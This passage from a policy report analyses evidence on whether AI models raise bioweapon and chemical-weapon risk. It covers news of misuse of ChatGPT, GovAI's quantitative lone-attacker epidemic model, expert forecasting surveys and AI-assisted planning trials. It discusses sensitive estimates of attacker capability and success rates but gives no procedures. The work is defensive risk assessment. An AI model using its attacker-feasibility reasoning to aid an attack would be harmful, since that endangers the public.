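The closest comparison involves OpenAI, and much of the information came from employees who spoke to journalists. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. It found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. The company banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The Decoder notes that the law did not require it to. OpenAI said it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

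These users seem to have been quite different from Anthropic's scientists. Some of the answers they received were simple enough for a high-school student to follow. But the count of "hundreds", like the count of five, does not give a rate of misuse, since it may include novelists and curious teenagers as well as would-be poisoners.

OpenAI publishes its own reports on misuse, but they have often dealt with other subjects, such as influence operations in its June 2026 report. The company said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned chemical or biological weapons. Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community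 Safety Report in 2027.

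## GovAI's model of the yearly risk from a lone attacker

Attack databases and usage records do not show how much an AI model's test results should change an estimate of the risk. In a 2025 report, Righetti tries to work this out with a short series of multiplications that converts a hypothetical test result into a number of deaths per year.

The model covers only what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. It excludes states, larger organisations, toxins and chemical weapons, and largely excludes the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. He chose this scenario because epidemics can kill far more people than most other attacks, and because experts and well-resourced groups may already be capable of causing one, so AI would help them less.

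### The six quantities

The model's equation is:

Expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who would try × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

"People" means those with the relevant education and enough money to attempt the project. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus under good conditions. Operational success is the share of those who would also manage everything outside the laboratory without being stopped. Multiplying these three gives the number of people who could carry out an attack. The "share who would try" is the fraction who would put at least a month of effort into an attack in a given year. An epidemic means at least 10,000 deaths.

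Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He mainly uses the STEM graduates to represent novices. He also rates the evidence behind each quantity.

| Quantity | Doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
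| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert estimates and forecasts | Low |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | Past plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Comparison with other violence | Low |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low |
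| Deaths if one occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural pandemics | High |

Even the well-supported figures involve judgement. He calculated that there were about 100,000 people with doctorates, then raised the figure to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. The estimate of deaths draws on a large literature, but it assumes that a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. It also depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that average to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

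He had almost no direct data on laboratory success. An earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated a 55% to 75% chance of success for highly skilled people, while the forecasting survey he helped to run implied about 11% for people with doctorates. A rough check based on error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery, gave about 13%. His 20% estimate is a compromise between these figures.

The forecasts also depend on how soon people give up. He estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The few who persist account for most of the expected successes among STEM graduates. An AI model would therefore have to help people succeed within about three to six months to make a large difference, because most would have given up by then.

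The comparisons for operational success are less closely related to the subject. They include assassination plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 6% of which injured or killed the target, and large, sophisticated heists, 78% of which succeeded. He uses these figures as lower and upper limits. He kept much of his reasoning for the 20% chance of an epidemic out of the report because it was sensitive, and offered more detail to some decision-makers on request. Other readers have to take the estimate largely on trust.

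### Working through the baseline

Multiplying the central values in the table gives the following results for a world without further advances in AI.

| Group | People who could succeed | Yearly chance that one of them tries | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates | 20,000 | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| STEM graduates | 66,000 | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
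| Total | 152,000 | 0.87% | 0.17% |

People with doctorates make up about 0.07% of the population in the model but account for about 70% of the risk. Multiplying the total chance of 0.17% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year.

Righetti himself reports 89,000 people who could succeed, a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths. His chance of an epidemic is nearly the same as the one above, but his other two figures are about half as large.

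The gap arises because he gave each quantity a range instead of multiplying central values. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figures are medians, so half the runs came out higher and half lower. His 90% credible interval, the range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 0.02% to 1.4% for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 146 to 35,000 for expected deaths.

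A median can be far below an average when a few outcomes are very large. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people. The median is 1 million, but the average is 3.7 million. The model's 2.5 million is also an average, taken from a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If that range is log-normal (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten), its median is 1 million. Multiplying 0.17% by 1 million gives 1,700 deaths, close to the simulated 2,000.

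The same thing seems to have happened with the number of capable people. The body of the report gives 22,000 people with doctorates, 100,000 STEM graduates and 49,000 others. These add up to 171,000, nearly twice the reported total of 89,000. The total is a median, but the group figures look like means.

"Expected deaths" normally means an average, which is what someone needs to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, his interval implies an average of about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the published figure.

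The report's summary table also appears to contradict the body of the report. The table gives 67% as the share of people with doctorates who "would still be caught or stopped" at the operational stage, while the body gives 65% as the share who succeed. The body is right, because it shows 33,000 people with doctorates who could succeed in the laboratory falling to 22,000 after the operational stage, so about two thirds succeed at that stage.

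Treating the row as a failure rate also gives a yearly chance of 0.17%, because the number of capable people with doctorates falls while the number in the other groups rises, so the final probability would not have revealed the mistake. But the share of the risk from people with doctorates would fall from 70% to about 36%. The figure for the other two groups is less certain, since the report gives 26% in one table, 33% in another and 50% in the text. Across those values, the total varies only between 0.16% and 0.20%.

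### What crossing the thresholds would change

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds, each of which he defines by the result of a randomized controlled trial. In the laboratory trial, AI would add ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who complete a demanding virology task within three months, for example raising it from 1% to 11%. The comparison group would have the internet and AI models no better than the best of 2023. In the planning trial, STEM graduates would spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI, and judges chosen by the US national security community would give the plans an average score of seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 in RAND's earlier planning study.

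If AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%). Median expected deaths would rise to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000), and the average would be nearly 60,000. The chance of an epidemic rises less than the number of capable people (sevenfold compared with elevenfold) because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to attempt an attack.

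In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, and expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year.

Only part of the increase comes from what the trials would measure. He raises the laboratory success rate among STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, but he also doubles it for people with doctorates and raises it tenfold for everyone else. He also doubles the share of people without doctorates who would attempt an attack, because more people may try if it is easier. Adding these changes one at a time to the central values shows how much each contributes.

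| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Higher laboratory success for STEM graduates only | 0.57% |
| Higher laboratory success for all groups | 0.81% |
| Higher laboratory success for all groups, and more people trying | 1.38% |

The last figure is higher than his simulated 1.05% for the reasons already given. About a third of the total increase comes from the change that the laboratory trial would test directly. Nearly half comes from the assumption about intent, which no test of a model's abilities could confirm.

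The planning threshold does not directly change any number in GovAI's model. Better plans should raise operational success, but people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory would probably be less able than those who could already succeed without it. The model leaves operational success unchanged, on the assumption that these two effects roughly cancel.

He values the 12,000 additional deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. He argues that this would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework, which defines the term as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The comparison is loose because his number averages many years in which nothing happens with a rare year in which millions die, while OpenAI's definition seems to describe harm that has occurred.

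### Estimating intent from other kinds of violence

No one has a direct count of people who would start an epidemic if they could, so Righetti uses reference classes. These are sets of comparable events that can suggest how often something happens when it has rarely or never happened before. He works out several in an appendix to his report.

| Reference class | How he gets the rate | People per attempt in a year |
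|---|---|---|
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents other than toxins | 13 cases in 30 years, assuming half involved people with degrees | 100 million |
| Groups that might have chosen an epidemic weapon | About 2.5 cases since 1970, judged from their histories | 450 million |
| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 400 million |
| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose | Six attempts since 1970 | 3 million |
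| US mass shootings | 845 from 1976 to 2018 | 12 million |
| People with beliefs that might justify an epidemic | Number of believers × share likely to act violently | 2 billion |

The rates differ by a factor of almost 700, and none of the classes is a close match. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic must be at least ten times as rare as pilot suicides or mass shootings, so he uses those two only to set an upper limit. For the belief-based estimate, he uses the size of online communities to gauge how many people hold extreme views, then applies rates of violence from other movements. He expects this estimate to be too low because it leaves out people without an ideology. The survey produced much higher rates, but he gave them little weight because some of the answers seemed absurd, such as the figure of one person in 1,000 that two respondents gave.

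The appendix combines these sources into a best guess of one attempt per billion people a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main model instead uses a rate for STEM graduates of 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million, which is about 30 times as high. The low end of its 90% range is about one in 330 million, so the range excludes the appendix's best guess.

An arithmetic error may explain part of the gap. In the appendix, he calculates that 32 plots against presidents, spread over about 175 million adults and nearly 80 years, come to one per 400 million people a year. In the main text, he gives this as 32 per 400 million, which is 32 times as high, and rounds it to 0.1 per million. His final figure of 0.03 per million is roughly the geometric mean of that number and the 0.01 per million from recorded cases. He doesn't say exactly how he combined the two, but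 the error could well have affected the result.

A rate higher than one in a billion might be right, given how many plots the databases probably miss. But the report doesn't show how he got from one estimate to the other, and the choice greatly affects the result. If STEM graduates and everyone else had a rate of one in a billion, doubling to two in a billion once AI crossed the thresholds, the central values would give a yearly chance of 0.12% at baseline and 0.30% afterwards. The added risk would be about a seventh of what the main figures imply, and most of it would come from people with doctorates. The model's warning about novices therefore depends largely on a rate that its appendix estimates to be far lower.

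### Eleven reviewers

Righetti paid six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to review a draft in March and April 2025, and asked each to spend about five hours on it. They gave a low and a high value for each quantity, saw the overall estimate the model calculated from those values, and could give a different one if they distrusted the result. They also saw summaries of each other's answers and could revise their own.

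| | Baseline | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic: author | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic: reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths: author | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths: reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The medians are close, but the reviewers had read his reasoning and his numbers before giving their own. He acknowledges that he accepted a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen, in exchange for better-informed answers. He looked for experts with different views but recruited them by convenience, and one of them, Gary Ackerman, had co-written START's study of past attacks.

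The medians also don't show how sharply the reviewers disagreed. On several quantities, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Reviewers differed on whether people with technical degrees were more or less likely to become violent extremists. One reviewer did not believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all, while another expected AI to have an even stronger effect than most people did.

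The six experts' median estimates are hard to reconcile. The median for the chance of an epidemic tripled when AI crossed the thresholds, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Nothing in that scenario makes an epidemic less deadly, so the two should have risen by about the same proportion. With six people, a median can depend on one or two answers, and the experts were free to depart from the model. One reported losing track of their own views while working through it.

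### Quantities that depend on each other

Several reviewers objected to treating the stages as independent, since people who succeed at one are more likely to succeed at the next. Multiplying the average success rates for the whole population would therefore give too low a result. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and tried to correct for it by raising his estimate of operational success. To keep the model simple, he made the adjustment by judgement instead of adding a formal measure of correlation. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to estimate this way.

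Ability and intent may also rise together. In the model, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the share who would attempt an attack to one in a million, alone, left it below 33,000. With both changes, the median passed 100,000. A test that measures only ability could therefore miss much of the danger if easier attacks also attract more attackers.

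If the model underestimates how hard such an attack is, it probably does so at more than one stage, and the errors would compound. A simulation that draws each quantity separately lets high and low values partly cancel, which makes the final range too narrow.

### Can terrorism be given a probability?

Researchers debated this kind of calculation long before language models existed. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as industrial plants, where they can often study how parts fail. The US Department of Homeland Security applied similar methods to terrorism, multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended the practice in 2010, arguing that probabilities about terrorists, like those about machines or natural hazards, are conditional on current knowledge.

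One objection is that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never occurred. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reached this conclusion in a study of catastrophic terrorist attacks for the Pentagon. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes its warning that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON did see some value in assuming that rare events are related to more common ones that researchers can model reliably. Righetti, who lists JASON's study among the works he built on, makes a similar assumption when he uses reference classes. But the assumption that people who would start an epidemic resemble, say, assassins is just as hard to test.

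A second objection is that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may read risk assessments and respond to them, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. If defenders publish a ranking of likely attacks and the attacker avoids the ones at the top, publishing the ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker instead takes it as advice about what works, even a random ranking would become accurate.

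Secrecy does not remove the problem, because an attacker may learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox give the example of two attacks that would each kill a million people. Both sides believe attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%. The defender can protect fully against one, saving 900,000 lives if that attack succeeds, or partly against both, saving 800,000 lives whichever succeeds. Since B looks better to the attacker, a defender using a conventional analysis would put everything into stopping B.

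Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- protecting against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting against both: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender does better by spreading its protection, even though its original probabilities were accurate.

This criticism applies less to Righetti's baseline than to a ranking of targets, since he estimates a general level of risk and does not say where an attack will come. It applies more to his scenarios. He includes one reaction by attackers, the doubling of intent, but not others, such as switching to another company's model when one developer adds safeguards. He also assumes that AI only raises the chance of success, but accurate advice from a model might persuade some people that their plans were hopeless. In Brown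 and Cox's example, an attacker who cannot check the two options always tries option B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can check both attacks only 72% of the time, but always succeeds. Better information leads to fewer attacks but more successful ones, so someone counting only attempts would wrongly see an improvement.

Righetti accepts that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude and that some of it may never go away. He argues that developers and governments have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that a simple model lets people see the assumptions and argue about them. An interactive version lets readers put in their own values. This is a good defence of publishing the model, though not of its numbers. Readers can discover that the estimate of intent differs thirtyfold between two parts of the argument, which they couldn't have done if an expert had simply called the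 risk "moderate".

Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option whose worst expected result, across all the plausible probabilities, is least bad, which avoids having to settle on one number. Righetti's range for the added yearly harm in the two-threshold scenario runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented a fifth of that harm would save at least $2 billion a year, so it would be worth having anywhere in the range. If the appendix's lower rate of intent is correct, his central estimate would fall to around $15 billion, which is still inside the range. The safeguard would therefore still be worth its cost, provided that AI had crossed the thresholds.

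## Expert forecasts and a test of their accuracy

Righetti had no direct data for several parts of his model, so he relied partly on the judgement of experts and forecasters. In the formal version of this method, called expert elicitation, researchers ask people for probabilities under stated conditions and then combine the answers.

### Turning opinions into probabilities

In a Delphi study, a common way to collect expert judgments, participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds the IDEA protocol, which is meant to reduce overconfidence, and records an interval around each expert's best guess.

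The organisers then have to choose how to combine the answers. Reporting the median instead of the average keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result, but it also hides that answer, which is a problem if it is right.

The wording of the question also affects how a forecast is scored. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. START's data show a surge of such attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, so whether the predicted event happened depends on how large an attack had to be to count.

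### The 2025 survey

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, was the largest survey of forecasts on AI and biological weapons when it came out in 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI models had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

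The median expert put the risk at 0.3% unconditionally, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by similar amounts.

Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. The institute found some of them through workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously.

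The superforecasters gave similar answers, although they had disagreed with specialists in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters in that tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the specialists did, except for natural disease, where the medians were close (1% and 0.85%).

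Groups can have similar median forecasts even when individuals disagree widely. The institute's chart of the 2025 results gives 95% confidence intervals for the median, which indicate how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. A later survey by the institute, with 77 respondents and a similar question, gives a better idea of the disagreement. A quarter of those respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

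The 2025 survey also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if models were protected against users who try to get past their refusals and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thus expected the two measures together to remove about 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

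This is a forecast of how well the safeguards would work, not a test of them. The scenario also assumed that the most capable models would be proprietary, so it did not cover the case where anyone can download one. The screening law was not in place either when TIME reported in July 2025 that DNA companies had no legal duty to screen orders.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could actually make a virus, and at 1.5% if a model did well on the virology troubleshooting test. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the first situation seems much more dangerous. Respondents may have assumed that a model with such a high score would have other dangerous abilities too. Or they may have had a general sense that more capable AI means more risk, without distinguishing much between abilities.

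### A condition that came true early

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published test results showing that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of the test. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

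TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", wrongly presents a conditional forecast as a claim about cause and effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the difference with an election. The economy may be worse in the years after one party wins, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped that party win. Similarly, someone told to imagine that AI would match top virologists by early 2026 might have inferred that AI was advancing quickly in general, and raised the risk estimate for that reason. The benchmark score itself need not have caused any of the extra risk.

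The survey's own numbers imply that respondents should have seen the condition as unlikely. The overall forecast ought to be an average of the forecasts with and without it:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the probability of meeting the condition by early 2026, and r is the risk if AI does not meet it. Since r cannot be negative, q cannot be more than 20%. This limit applies strictly to one person who holds both median views, and only roughly to a group.

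Such a person should have changed their forecast to 1.5% when the condition came true, unless they had learned something else in the meantime. The institute said it planned to ask the same experts again. It has since published the survey of 77 people, in which the median was again 0.3%. It ran that survey after August 2025, when the virology result had been public for months.

The comparison is imperfect because the question had changed slightly, the sample was different, and developers had begun adding safeguards. But the experts may have mispredicted their own reactions, perhaps because a high test score seemed less alarming once a widely available model had achieved it and no disaster had followed. If so, the fivefold increase reflects how people imagined such a model in early 2025 more than it reflects the danger from o3.

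### Predicting a laboratory trial

The later survey collected predictions about the result of an experiment before anyone knew it. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomized controlled trial of whether AI models helped novices complete three core laboratory tasks. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of participants would complete all three. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

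| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts were between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected AI to help them, but it did not measurably help. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded, whereas the median forecast implied about 21.

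The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, it is hard to be sure. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the respondents, the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of the samples, so the ranking is likely but not certain to be correct.

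The ranking also depends on which part of the prediction is judged. Dividing the median forecast for success with AI by the median without it gives a rough forecast of relative uplift. By this measure, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the rate by only a third. The virologists were closer to the trial's result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a ratio of 0.79, meaning slightly fewer successes with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes in either group, the trial could not rule out a doubling.

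The test did show that the forecasts of absolute success rates were too high. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 2% to 13%, and every forecaster group's median for participants with AI was above that range.

### How opinions moved

Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, Parry and colleagues' main text gives 0.3% as the original median for all 77 respondents, while a footnote implies that it was 0.2%. The number of respondents who changed their estimates is therefore better evidence of a shift than the medians.

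The estimates also moved closer together, but this may not mean they became more accurate. The respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and people often move towards a group's view whether or not it is right.

In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti (2026) argues that recording predictions in advance made the trial more useful, because people could otherwise have said afterwards that they had expected no effect. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, also warns that such experiments may underestimate how much AI can help people who have more time to learn to use it. That would be a reasonable ground for leaving an estimate unchanged.

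The institute also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would reach 1.3%.

One simple interpretation of these answers splits the risk into a part that rises in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory and a part that stays the same. If the first part is a share s of today's risk, a fivefold uplift multiplies the total by 1 + 4s. Setting this equal to 0.7 ÷ 0.3 gives s = 0.33. The same calculation for a tenfold increase, from 5% to 50%, gives 0.37. The median respondent therefore answered as though about a third of the risk depended on what novices can do in a laboratory. The rest could come from skilled attackers, states and accidental releases, which the institute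 counts as "human-caused".

Respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They could be too cautious this time. Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did. In the two surveys, forecasters erred in both directions, first expecting AI to take years longer than it did to beat virologists on a test, and then expecting it to help novices in a laboratory more than it did.

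### What one trial says about the forecasters

Parry and colleagues scored each respondent on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. But the questions were all about one trial, so they were not independent tests of accuracy. Anyone who overestimated the novices in general would probably have done badly on many of them.

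Research on other experiments makes the result less surprising. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied predictions for 100 research projects and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and the more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Still, the average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect. If laboratory trials follow the same pattern, an assessor could reasonably use a panel's average forecast and expect the true effect to be somewhat smaller.

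Predicting an epidemic is much harder than predicting the trial because it requires judging not only how quickly beginners learn and how well they use a chatbot, but also who wants to cause an epidemic, whether anyone would stop them and how the disease would spread. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately disagreed about the risk of an outbreak. Before they saw the trial's result, their median estimate was 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% median for everyone, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

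The outbreak forecasts are for 2028, so by 2029 people should know whether a major human-caused epidemic occurred that year. Because the forecast risks are small, an uneventful year would be weak evidence about who was right. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 such years in a row to favour a forecaster who says 0.3% over one who says 1.5% by ten to one.

### When judgement is the only source

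Supporters of elicitation reply that some quantities have no better source. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of data on real incidents, with biology, where sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of practically zero. The paper therefore treats structured elicitation as the critical source for estimates of uplift. It recommends including weapons and defence specialists on panels alongside biologists, and training panellists to give accurate probabilities.

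This is a good argument for asking experts, since developers have to decide on release either way, but it is not a reason to trust the experts' answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that groups of human experts disagree on these topics, so even their estimates are an uncertain baseline.

Forecasts can also vary greatly with the choice of panel and question. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, 272 AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Another expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in mid-2026, put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The institute counts only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so some of the gap may come from how each study defined catastrophe.

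Replacing human experts with AI models could make elicitation cheaper, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes checking the models' estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard showing four leading models' estimates of risks that include human-caused epidemics. The institute notes that a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark, too, can only score questions whose outcomes are known. Alexander also reports that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

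A more promising approach is to ask experts about quantities that someone can later measure. Before Active Site's trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do the laboratory work. The trial measured novices' success rate on one set of tasks, and that rate can replace a guess in a model such as Righetti's. No trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic, so that figure will still depend on judgement.

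## Amazon's study of attack plans written with and without AI

Planning studies replace some of this judgement with measurement by comparing attack plans that volunteers write with and without an AI model. Amazon and Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, published one of the largest such studies in July 2026. It is the main public evidence that covers chemical as well as biological misuse.

### Earlier planning studies

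Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe RAND's exercise, which used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Four experts scored each plan's biology from 1 to 9, and four others scored its operations. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the average, 5.

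The main comparison covers only 12 of the 15 teams. The four teams with only internet access averaged 3.52, and the eight that also had a model averaged 3.30. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the models could have hindered the teams or helped them modestly. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND considered satisfactory.

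Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. The best and worst plans both came from the three remaining teams, all of which had a model. However, the best plan did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly tested its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with individuals instead of teams. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each completed five written tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists, whose version did not refuse dangerous questions, and by 0.25 points for the students.

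OpenAI did not count either gain as statistically significant because it had applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many. Without a correction, 20 tests at the usual 5% cutoff would produce about one false positive by chance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. Walsh (2024) made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and questioned whether statistical significance was enough to judge such experiments. OpenAI also had doubts, because these methods mainly guard against false alarms, while overlooking a real danger could do much more harm.

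*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta study in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack. Pairs with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than pairs without it. Gupta and colleagues, who carried out the Amazon study, report a less reassuring result from a 2025 Anthropic trial, which found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 but had only eight to ten people in each group.

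For Amazon's previous check, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nemesys put 120 prompts to the model and asked three experts to score the answers, without involving any users. The model refused 17% of the prompts. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys judged that the model had an ability necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological threats.

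### From a threshold to a set of tests

Amazon's safety framework sets a single capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Most of these words are open to interpretation, so Gupta and colleagues gave each part of the definition its own test.

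For the chemical and biological parts of the study, the researchers defined a non-expert as someone who had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had not completed a degree in it. They left out complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's advice, and experts, who might not need it.

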